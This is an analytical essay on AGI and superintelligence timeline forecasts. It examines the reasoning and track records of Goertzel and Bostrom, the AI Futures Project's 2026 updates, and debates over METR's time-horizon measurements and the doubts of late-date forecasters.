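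The first half of this is reasonable, at least for those ten years. In December 2015 Goertzel was amazed that OpenAI had a billion dollars for open-source AI, and noted that it planned to spend the money over ten years or more. By Chace's account, Goertzel thinks AGI or longer human lives should get money on the scale of the $4 trillion that the US government spent after the 2008 financial crisis, mostly on banks and insurance companies. Nobody came close to spending that much on either in the 2010s.

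The "therefore" is harder to accept. A world that doesn't try gets no singularity if Goertzel is right, but it also gets none if the problem takes fifty years however many people work on it. The 2010s look the same in both cases. The effort his forecast depended on wasn't made, so the decade doesn't count for or against it.

His own project, OpenCog, provides a small test. At the end of 2015 he described it as promising but at an early stage, without any great demonstrations, and he hoped to change that within a year. Two years later SingularityNET raised $36 million by selling digital tokens, and he wrote that he had finally found significant funding for his ideas about AGI. By June 2018 OpenCog could control Sophia, a humanoid robot, stably and in real time, which he said had taken years of work.

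Nearly nine years after the token sale, the project has not produced AGI. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a lack of money is what holds his approach back, because $36 million is small beside OpenAI's first billion, and he had asked for several teams. A larger problem is that he made the forecast for his own project conditional on "reasonable funding" without giving a figure, so he can explain any delay by saying that the funding was too small.

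Companies have since spent many times OpenAI's first billion on AI, and several are openly trying to build AGI. If Goertzel's condition was only that people try very hard, they have met it, and his ten years began sometime in the last several years. Starting in 2020 gives a deadline of 2030, close to his current date, although the choice of 2020 is fairly arbitrary.

He would probably not accept that the condition has been met. In 2020 he said that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google were spending their resources on "intellectual dead ends", and he wanted the effort to go into methods like his own. He had already said in 2016 that deep learning was only 15% of the story, so this isn't an excuse he made up afterwards. But a forecast of ten years if we fund the right approach is much less useful to people who don't already know which approach is right.

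In the same interview he made an unconditional prediction, which has held up badly. He expected deep learning to stall fairly soon and thought this would set off the AGI revolution. Six years later, deep neural networks are still central to the strongest AI systems and are still improving. By 2024 he was citing the progress of LLMs as a reason to expect AGI soon. He may still be right that LLMs can't reach AGI alone, but the spending he dismissed has produced some of the best evidence for his date.

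### His stake in the date

Goertzel makes his living trying to build AGI. *Goertzel CV May 2021* (Goertzel, 2021) lists him as chief executive and chief scientist of SingularityNET and chief scientist of its spin-off projects. Info-Tech Research Group's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over* reports that he also leads the company TrueAGI and the OpenCog Foundation. According to TechRadar's *‘Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad’*, he is also chief executive of the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, which has its own digital token.

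People who raise money for AGI benefit most when investors believe that it is close but still needs funding. Goertzel's forecast of five to seven years, given reasonable funding, would encourage both beliefs. He also wants AGI to come sooner, so his hopes and his financial interest both favour an early date.

He may still be sincere, since he expected superhuman machines long before he had anything to sell. As a child in the early 1970s, he found a second-hand copy of *The Prometheus Project*, in which the physicist Gerald Feinberg predicted machines smarter than people within a few decades, and the argument made sense to him. He has also asked other experts for their estimates, in the survey *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011).

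Of the three lines of evidence Goertzel gave in Panama, his stake matters most for Hyperon, because he is judging his own system's prospects and outsiders have to take his word for them. A forecaster with no connection to OpenCog could make the rest of his case for 2029, which relies on Kurzweil's trends and the progress of LLMs.

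## Nick Bostrom: possibly soon, with no year promised

Since 1997, Bostrom has written about the arrival of superintelligence, and he has mostly argued that nobody should feel sure of a date, early or late. Unlike Goertzel, he has no system to build and no date by which he expects AGI.

He began with the same computing trends as Moravec and Kurzweil, and many readers took the result for the same kind of forecast.

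### The 1997 calculation

Bostrom wrote *How Long Before Superintelligence?* in 1997 and published it in 1998. Its abstract offers "the case for believing" that superhuman AI will exist within the first third of this century, or by 2033. He estimated how much computing a brain does, when computers would match it, and when neuroscientists would know enough to supply the software.

For a high estimate of the brain's computing power, he counted signals. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses (connections to other neurons). A synapse carries about 100 signals a second, and he allowed five bits of information for each signal:

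10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He rounded this to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together before a signal stands out from the noise, and a computer could perhaps do the work of a whole group with far fewer operations.

Bostrom's low estimate is Moravec's 10¹⁴, scaled up from the retina. This would be too low if the retina used its neurons less efficiently than the rest of the brain does. Bostrom thought the retina was probably more efficient, since edge detection is a low-level task that evolution has presumably optimized.

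The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Bostrom projected future speeds from that figure using Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles at a fairly steady rate. He tried doubling times of 12 and 18 months.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Scale up from the retina | Simulate every neuron |
| Operations per second | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁷ |
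| Date if power doubles every 12 months | 2004 | 2015 |
| Date if power doubles every 18 months | 2008 | 2024 |

(The dates in the last column fit the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which is about seventeen doublings above the 1997 record. The rounded figure gives roughly 2014 and 2022.)

These dates are for the best supercomputer in the world, and Bostrom thought AI researchers might wait up to ten more years for a machine that powerful. In the slowest case, that wait would run from 2024 to 2034, so superintelligence would just miss the first third of the century even if the software were ready. He expected some of this delay to disappear, because anyone who could simulate single neurons would probably have found shortcuts by then.

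The later dates also rely on Moore's law beyond about 2012, after which Bostrom thought it had little predictive power. Computers might well keep getting faster after that, but a forecaster would need some other reason to predict that they will.

### Software from the study of the brain

Bostrom wanted an intelligent machine to learn as a child does, from its surroundings and from people, rather than rely on programmers to write out everything it knows. Cameras and microphones could already supply the experience, but researchers lacked the brain's learning rules and the structure a brain has before it learns anything.

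Most artificial neural networks of the time learned by backpropagation, which measures the error in a network's output and works backwards to adjust the connections that caused it. Bostrom thought this worked well for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly beyond that. It also needed a detailed error signal, which the real world seldom provides. He guessed that the brain uses only a few learning rules, perhaps two or three, and that neuroscientists were close to finding them.

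The brain's initial structure worried him more. If genes lay down a separate and very complicated circuit for each mental ability, researchers would have to work out all the circuits before they could copy them. Bostrom cited evidence that suggests otherwise. When researchers connected the visual input of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, that part became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. Children can often recover from large injuries to the cortex, because other areas take over the lost functions. The cortex therefore seems to start out as a fairly general learning device, and there may not be much structure to copy.

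Whales are a problem for this argument, since their cortices are much larger than ours and they have no abstract language. Bostrom replied that the difference might result from a few simple settings, such as an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships. He pointed out that human intelligence evolved quickly, which left little time for detailed new circuitry to evolve.

From this, Bostrom offered "a wild guess" that researchers would know enough in about fifteen years, by 2012. He grew firmer as the paper went on, and by the conclusion he called it "not implausible" that the principles would be known well enough by then.

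The big advances came from backpropagation, which Bostrom thought would not scale. Developers now use it to train networks vastly larger than a few thousand neurons. He correctly expected that a general learning method with enough hardware could do much of the work that earlier researchers had tried to do by hand, but he was wrong about where the method would come from, so we can learn little about AI from the neuroscience date.

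Bostrom also blamed weak hardware for AI's disappointing results in the 1970s and 1980s. He argued that researchers could not have succeeded then because their computers had roughly the processing power of an insect, and that this obstacle was about to disappear. McCarthy's view that the field lacked theory explains the failures just as well.

### Four postscripts and a correction

Bostrom added four postscripts to the paper. In 1998 and 2000 he reported that hardware was on schedule or slightly ahead. IBM was planning a computer called Blue Gene that would exceed 10¹⁵ operations per second in about 2005. By October 2005 the fastest machine was a Blue Gene that had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴, about a quarter of that speed. It still passed the low estimate of the brain's computing power within the predicted window of 2004 to 2008.

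The 2005 postscript also made the upper end of the calculation less secure. A Swiss project, Blue Brain, had set out to simulate 10,000 neurons in fine detail. Simulating a whole brain at that level would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, two hundred times Bostrom's high estimate. With the same doubling times, supercomputers would reach that speed between 2022 and 2030. Bostrom didn't think AI would need so much detail, but nobody had shown how much could be left out. He also saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI in the years leading up to the postscript.

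In a postscript of March 2008, Bostrom corrected how people had read the paper. He explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, because someone could also make a case against. All things considered, he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability of less than 50%.

That is only an upper limit, and it would fit a probability of 45% or 5%. It does mean that his median estimate in 2008 was later than 2033, if he had one at all. (A person who gives "never" more than half of the probability has no median date.)

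Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of AI predictions, still follows the earlier reading. It lists Bostrom's paper as a forecast made in 1998 with a predicted arrival of 2033, and marks it as open. It quotes a sentence from the abstract that refers to "the next [i.e. this] century". The bracketed words come from the 2008 postscript, where they appear just before Bostrom explains that he had not meant to make this prediction.

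If 2033 passes without superintelligence, the archive will presumably record a failed prediction. But Bostrom put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%, so this is the outcome he considered more likely.

### Fifty years instead of thirty-five

Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, asked what might happen by the middle of the century. He used the same range for the brain's computing power but assumed a slower doubling time of two years. The best supercomputer would then reach the high estimate before 2019. He seems to have started from IBM's planned Blue Gene, because going from 10¹⁵ in 2005 to 10¹⁷ takes between six and seven doublings, or about thirteen years. Starting from the speed Blue Gene had actually reached by 2005 would give about 2022.

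Bostrom wrote, correctly, that the exact numbers didn't matter much. Supercomputers passed 10¹⁷ in the late 2010s, and his argument required only that they do so well before 2050.

Bostrom described two routes to the software. Researchers could learn the brain's basic principles and build a system with a toddler's ability to learn, which they would then have to educate. Or they could use very small machines to take apart a frozen brain, record every neuron and connection, and run the result on a computer. The second method doesn't require understanding how people think, since the copy would think the same way as the original. It does require a scanning technology that didn't exist in 2000 and still doesn't exist.

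He concluded that there was "no warrant for dismissing" the possibility of machines with greater-than-human intelligence within fifty years. But he didn't promise them either, writing that the problem might be too difficult for human brains ever to solve. He thought people who described the world of 2050 without such machines were also making a large assumption, and should have to defend it.

The journal *Futures* published the paper in 2003 with five commentaries. In his reply, *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, Bostrom restated the claim as a "substantial probability" that machines will outsmart people within fifty years. This is stronger than his earlier wording, because someone could give the idea a 3% chance without dismissing it, but few people would call 3% substantial.

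The arguments in the 2000 paper support the weaker version better. They show that the hardware would probably exist and that two routes to the software might work, but not how likely either route was to work by 2050. The lack of good reasons to rule out superintelligence by then isn't by itself a good reason to expect it.

One critic, Jerry Ravetz, thought that anyone who followed the malfunctions of large computer systems would stop worrying about ever smarter machines, because faults grow with the size of the program. Bostrom answered that this applies mainly to software written by hand. Brains work well despite their unreliable parts, he argued, so a machine built on similar principles could tolerate errors. Another critic, Ellen Jenkins, was astonished that Bostrom treated cameras and robot arms as an adequate substitute for human experience. Bostrom replied that people with severe sensory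 or movement impairments can develop normal minds with much less contact with the world than a computer could have.

Both replies remove a reason to think machine intelligence must take a very long time. Neither shows how long it will take, and Bostrom did not claim that they did.

### The conclusion of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom based the date in his 1998 paper on a calculation. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he relied on expert opinion, which he trusted even less. He concluded that a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person (HLMI) had "a fairly sizeable chance of being developed by mid-century" and a "non-trivial chance" of coming considerably sooner or much later. He added that superintelligence might follow fairly soon afterwards.

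He called this a weak conclusion, reasonable until someone had better data or analysis. The conclusion includes no numbers, but elsewhere in the chapter he explained how he differed from the experts. In a survey he ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller, the experts' combined answers gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2075. Bostrom thought this was too confident. He thought the chance that HLMI would still not exist by 2100 was higher than 10%, even assuming that scientific work continues without major disruption.

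Bostrom is known for warning about superintelligence, yet he thought that AI experts gave too little weight to late dates. Newspapers seldom reported this. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* introduced him as someone who makes headlines by predicting that his readers might live to see machines enslave them. It also quoted his comparison of humanity to children playing with a bomb: "We have little idea when the detonation will occur".

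### Reasons to distrust the dates

Forecasters in the 1940s often expected intelligent machines in about twenty years. Bostrom observed that the expected date had since receded "at a rate of one year per year", so that forecasters in 2014 often still expected them in a couple of decades. He thought twenty years suited forecasters because it is soon enough to get attention but far enough away for several breakthroughs to happen first. It may also be about as long as a typical forecaster has left to work, which limits the embarrassment of being wrong.

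If he is right about this, people would have said "twenty years" whatever the truth was, so neither their predictions nor the failure of those predictions is good evidence about whether superintelligence will arrive early or late.

A sensible forecaster should also expect the predicted date to recede somewhat. Bostrom quotes Nils Nilsson, a veteran AI researcher who gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. Suppose 2030 passes without HLMI and Nilsson's estimate changes for no other reason. The 10% he had placed before 2030 is gone, and half of the remaining 90% is 45%, so his new median is the year by which he had originally given HLMI a 55% chance. If he had spread his probability evenly between 2050 and 2100, that year is about 2056. His median would have moved six years in the sixteen years after the book came out without any mistake on his part, though a median that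 moves a full year every year is harder to excuse.

Bostrom is also cautious because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Progress was slow because the difficulties were greater than the pioneers had foreseen, but we can't infer from this how much difficulty is left. Some problems that look hopeless turn out to have simple solutions. Chess at the highest level once seemed to require something close to general intelligence, but a surprisingly simple algorithm was enough. Bostrom speculated that general reasoning, or some key ability involved in programming, might also need only a simple algorithm.

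He compared AI research to astronomy before Copernicus. For over a thousand years, astronomers improved their predictions by adding more circles to a model with the Earth at its centre. Then a simpler theory replaced it. Someone who watched only the old model's steady improvement would have had no warning. In the same way, AI might be one missing idea away from much faster progress, and experts in the existing methods might not be able to tell.

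The book's forecast for Go is a small test of this. In 2012, the best Go programs played like very strong amateurs and were improving by about one dan (a grade of playing strength) a year. Bostrom noted that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade (around 2022). DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in 2017. The extrapolation was reasonable when he made it, but it was about five years too late because researchers then developed a new combination of methods.

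One game doesn't show that general intelligence will also come early. Bostrom thought that problems that look simple turn out to be hard more often than the reverse. Researchers have repeatedly underestimated how hard it is to make a system work reliably in the real world, and they tend to overrate their favourite techniques. But people who said a machine would "never" do some task have also often been wrong. A forecaster who knows only that experts make both kinds of mistake has reason to widen the range of dates, but no clear reason to make its midpoint earlier or later.

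This makes it a little strange that the book's conclusion relies on experts at all. AI Impacts' list of forecasts gives expert surveys and interviews as the basis for Bostrom's 2014 position. I don't think he was inconsistent, because he drew only a weak conclusion from this weak evidence. But a reader who trusts the surveys less than he did will find little in that chapter to support "fairly sizeable" over, say, "small but worth worrying about".

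He also suggested, as a rule for judging early dates, that a technology that will reshape the world in less than fifteen years probably already exists as a laboratory prototype. Applied in 2014, the rule implies that human-level AI before 2029 would probably need a prototype that already existed. Laboratories had neural networks by then, but the rule doesn't help determine whether they were that prototype, and people still disagree about it.

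### What he has said since 2025

In recent statements, Bostrom has put more weight on early dates. Al-Sibai's *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* quotes Bostrom's 2025 interview with The London Standard. He said of AI progress, "It's all happening now", and described the world as "on the track towards" AGI. He also said that year that we can't be confident superintelligence won't arrive within a year or two, although he thought it would more likely take somewhat longer.

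This seems to be a change from 2008, when Bostrom put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. Spread evenly over those twenty-five years, that is less than 2% a year, or less than 4% for any two years. Most people would say they were confident of something they thought 96% likely, so if Bostrom was no longer confident that superintelligence was more than two years away, he probably gave those two years more than 4%. The even spread is my assumption. He may have put most of the probability late in the period, in which case the change is smaller or there is none.

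In 2026 Bostrom told the Swiss news site Watson that AI had progressed more gradually than it might have. In the interview, *«L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années»*, he said that existing systems come close to human level, speak very natural language and understand our concepts. He thought people find it easier to take superintelligence seriously when they see AI improve from year to year, and that a sudden scientific discovery that led very quickly to superintelligence would have left much less time to prepare.

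In 2014 the possibility of a sudden discovery of this kind was one of Bostrom's main reasons for not ruling out an early date. Someone who expects AI to keep improving through steady work doesn't need to assume such a discovery, because a few more years of the same progress could now be enough. Superintelligence would arrive late only if that progress slowed down or reached something present methods can't do.

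In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also reported a common view that understanding language as well as a human adult does is about as hard as building human-level AI. Anyone who achieved that understanding would in all likelihood have human-level AI already, or be "but a very short step" away. If that view is right, the systems he described in 2026 are a sign that human-level AI is near. But it may be wrong, because chatbots write fluently and still fail at tasks that most adults manage. This suggests that fluent language may be easier to separate from general intelligence than researchers once thought.

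Bostrom's 2026 working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which IBTimes UK describes in *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*, is about when superintelligence ought to arrive, which is a different question from when it will.

### Whether a claim this wide can be wrong

Readers may suspect that no arrival date could prove Bostrom wrong. He said that human-level AI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, but that it might come considerably sooner or much later. That estimate fits arrival in 2028, arrival in 2050, or no arrival by 2150.

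No single outcome would refute Bostrom. The same goes for anyone who gives a probability between 0 and 1, including forecasters who name a favourite year. Outcomes still count for or against his statements, but in different ways for different statements.

| Bostrom's claim | Human-level AI and superintelligence arrive in 2030 | Neither arrives by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2008: less than 50% chance of superintelligence by 2033 | Counts against | Counts in favour |
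| 2014: fairly sizeable chance of HLMI by mid-century | Counts in favour | Counts against |
| 2014: more than 10% chance of no HLMI by 2100 | Counts against | Counts in favour |

Bostrom's 2008 estimate can be partly scored even without an exact number. If superintelligence arrives by 2033, any probability below 50% will have a worse Brier score than a forecast of 50%.

"Fairly sizeable" is much harder to score. One reader might take it to mean 25% and another 60%. If HLMI arrives by 2050, the first reading scores about 0.56, which is poor, and the second 0.16, which is good. I think the complaint is fair here. Bostrom published other people's percentages and said which were too high, and he could have given a few more of his own.

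The complaint is weaker as an objection to the width of his range, because a wide range conflicts with every forecast made with near certainty. Anyone who believed the "no later than 2030" that IEEE Spectrum attributed to Vinge would have to give almost no probability to later dates, and Bostrom says this is a mistake. He says the same to people who are sure that superintelligence is centuries away. His claims about how much anyone can know at present could turn out to be false. If a group of forecasters correctly predicted the main advances in AI year after year, with narrow ranges, that would be good evidence that the timing was more knowable than he thought.

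A wide range of possible dates can also change what people should do. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin about broad timelines, the philosopher Toby Ord advised keeping a balanced portfolio of approaches. He agreed that work aimed at an early arrival has some special advantages, because it is more concrete and more neglected. But a person unsure of the date has reason to support slower work as well.

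Suppose a foundation can pay for an emergency project, which will be useful only if superintelligence arrives within ten years, and a training programme, which will produce its first researchers after ten years. The foundation would drop the training programme if it were certain that superintelligence would arrive in 2030, and the emergency project if it were certain of 2080. With a 30% chance of arrival within ten years, each has a reasonable chance of being useful, so dropping either would be risky.

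The foundation still needs the 30% to decide how to divide its money. It might spend very little on the emergency project if the chance were 5%, and most of what it has if the chance were 60%. Bostrom's "non-trivial chance" could be 5% or 20%, so it doesn't help much with the budget. He didn't need a precise figure for his own practical conclusion in *Superintelligence*, which was that an intelligence explosion would deserve the most serious study even if people knew its probability was only moderately small.

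## Researchers who expect it within years, and those who expect a decade or more

Bostrom would have to be less cautious if a group of forecasters kept predicting AI's main advances correctly. The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, could try to do this because it publishes dated forecasts every few months. On 10 November 2026 it moved its forecast for AI that can take over AI research to 2027. It also reported that, under its own model, the speed-up that led to this change had less than a 4% chance of happening.

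Other researchers have seen the same progress and still expect superintelligence to take a decade or more. Some doubt that AI's test results carry over to ordinary work. Others think language models lack something that further training won't supply.

### How the forecasts reached 2027

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a month-by-month story in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence around the end of 2027. Many readers took the title for a firm prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

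The group forecasts several milestones on the way to superintelligence. One is an automated coder, meaning that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Another is a superhuman AI researcher, meaning that the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The milestone closest to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense is AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task.

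In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, as *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reported. In August the AI Futures Project described its timelines as only slightly shorter.

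The large change came after METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining work at the AI company Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's progress at about twice its historical pace and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. The estimate is very uncertain. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace.

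In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) worked out what this would mean for their dates. They projected that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive in July or September 2027 if they extended the recent rate of progress in a straight line, and in mid-2028 if they extended workers' own reports of how much AI helps them. They also ran their full model and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. All of them now think this AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

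Several of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. If METR overestimated the company's speed, several of the dates would be too early.

It also matters how much the authors should trust a measurement that their model had called very unlikely. Suppose a forecaster believes the old model and gives so large a speed-up a 4% chance. Suppose METR would report one 80% of the time if it were real, and 10% of the time if it were not. After reading the report, she should put the chance that the speed-up is real at

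(0.04 × 0.8) ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%.

These numbers are invented, but they show that the report alone shouldn't convince someone who trusted the model. She would also need to doubt the model, as the people who built it now do. They looked for what went wrong and reached no strong conclusion. Outsiders can't easily check the measurement either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

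In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the new dates are an improvement but go a little too far. He thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks people should have made much of this change months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their own pace. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano went further than the AI Futures Project, predicting that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months.

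By 19 November the defence press was covering the change. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

### Early dates from the companies

Several people who build AI had named early dates before METR's report. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the odds of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has given 2028 as his date for AGI since about 2011, and in 2023 he put the chance of reaching it by then at 50%. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won him a Nobel Prize, once expected AI to take 30 to 50 years to surpass people. In 2023 he cut this to between 5 and 20 years, without much confidence.

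Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in February 2025 that AI systems would amount to a country of highly intelligent people in a data centre "possibly by 2026 or 2027", and "almost certainly" no later than 2030. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), he wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he also called for slower work so that safety measures could catch up.

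| Forecaster | Stated | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 2023 | AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| Amodei | February 2025 | A "country of geniuses" in a data centre | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | 50% by mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | 50% by mid-2030 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI that builds its successor without people | 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
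| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | October 2026 | Superintelligence | About 50% by 2029 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

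Only Kokotajlo's October estimate, which comes from Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, uses the word superintelligence. Most of the others are for machines that might soon lead to it. Amodei's forecast would be the easiest to fault if it failed, because he said such a system would "almost certainly" exist by 2030.

### METR's time horizon

Many of these forecasters rely on one chart, which METR began publishing in 2025. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project's view that the tests behind the chart are the best available for "extrapolating to very capable AIs".

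The chart shows how the time horizon of AI systems has grown. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long those tasks take skilled people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then gave the same tasks to AI systems and fitted a curve to each system's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

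A system with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the system itself may need only a few minutes.

METR put the 50% time horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower limit of 16 hours and warned that measurements above that were unreliable with the tasks it had.

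The horizon has also been growing faster. METR estimated early on that it doubled every seven months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January 2026 figures, put growth at ten times a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months.

The best argument for the early dates is that they don't depend much on which of these rates is right. Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026.

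| Task length | Doublings needed | If it doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month of work (170 hours) | 3.4 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| A year of work (2,000 hours) | 7 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |

Even at the older, slower rate, AI would succeed at half of year-long tasks of this kind by 2030. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2045 has to argue that growth will slow much further, or that a machine could pass such tests and still be far from superintelligence.

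*METR Time Horizons* gives a reason to expect AI progress to slow somewhat. Companies have recently spent much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training rewards its successes. They could increase this spending very quickly while it was a small share of their budgets, but once it is a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the budgets themselves. The commentary predicted that this would slow progress in 2026 or 2027, but still gave a median estimate of three years to AGI.

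The readings also depend on which tasks METR uses. On its older set, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. On the newer set it was 3 hours and 34 minutes, more than 50% longer. The difference matters less for the trend than for any single reading, because a 50% error equals little more than half a doubling.

People have misjudged the trend in both directions. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August, but that didn't happen. That month, a commenter on tdo's post took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the curve in *AI 2027*, which reached four hours at the end of 2025. Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, so the curve seems to have been wrong by only a few months, though the comparison is rough because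 METR had changed its tasks in between.

On 20 November 2026 METR published new results that include longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

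The weakness in judgement matters because a superhuman AI researcher would have to choose what to study. Companies can train models on millions of coding attempts because a program can quickly check whether code runs, but nobody can check as quickly whether a research direction was good.

### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks forecasters should stop extending METR's chart, because AI companies have begun to publish how their systems perform on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he writes that AI agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The task lengths he estimates from general test scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

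Naam gives two reasons for the gap. Test designers prefer tasks with a clear right answer, which most real work doesn't have. METR also times generally skilled people, and an expert who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster. That difference in speed would explain only part of the 33-fold gap.

The 33-fold gap between test horizons and real ones doesn't by itself delay the early dates by much. It equals about five doublings, so if real horizons also double every four months, they are 20 months behind the tests, and a forecast of 2027 becomes 2029. The forecast moves to the 2030s or 2040s only if real horizons also grow more slowly. Naam argues that they do, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

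OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents in October did better on these longer tasks than agents in March did on tasks half as long. By that comparison, the length of task they could manage more than doubled in seven months.

If agents failed only because errors build up over time, an agent with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes would complete about 8% of three-hour tasks, because each task is about eleven 16-minute stretches with an 80% chance of success in each. The actual success rate on tasks of about three hours was 46%, so many failures on short tasks must have other causes, such as missing context or a broken tool. If one task in five failed for reasons like these, no system could have an 80% horizon of any length, however good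 it was at long tasks.

Naam's 16 minutes is therefore a poor guide to how much work an agent can do when things go well, but a better one to whether a company can leave the agent unsupervised. An automated coder has to replace people who deal with missing context and broken tools every day, so these failures are evidence against an early date even if they don't show much about the agent's intelligence.

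### What language models might lack

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article for MIT Technology Review, Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued for a late date because of what they called a "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about the brain, they find more that needs explaining, and their theories have to become more specialized and complicated, so each step towards understanding intelligence is harder than the last. Allen and Greaves thought that the software for Kurzweil's singularity would have to come from this slowing science, and that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

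By 2026, companies had built their strongest AI systems without a full theory of human thought, so slow progress in brain science did not hold them back as Allen expected. His argument might still apply to AI research if each improvement takes more researchers and computing power than the one before. Rapid progress in 2026 doesn't rule this out, because companies were also spending much more.

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, thinks that researchers are improving the wrong kind of system. In September 2026 he was still calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments compares the data that a model and a child learn from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, the child has taken in

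16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes.

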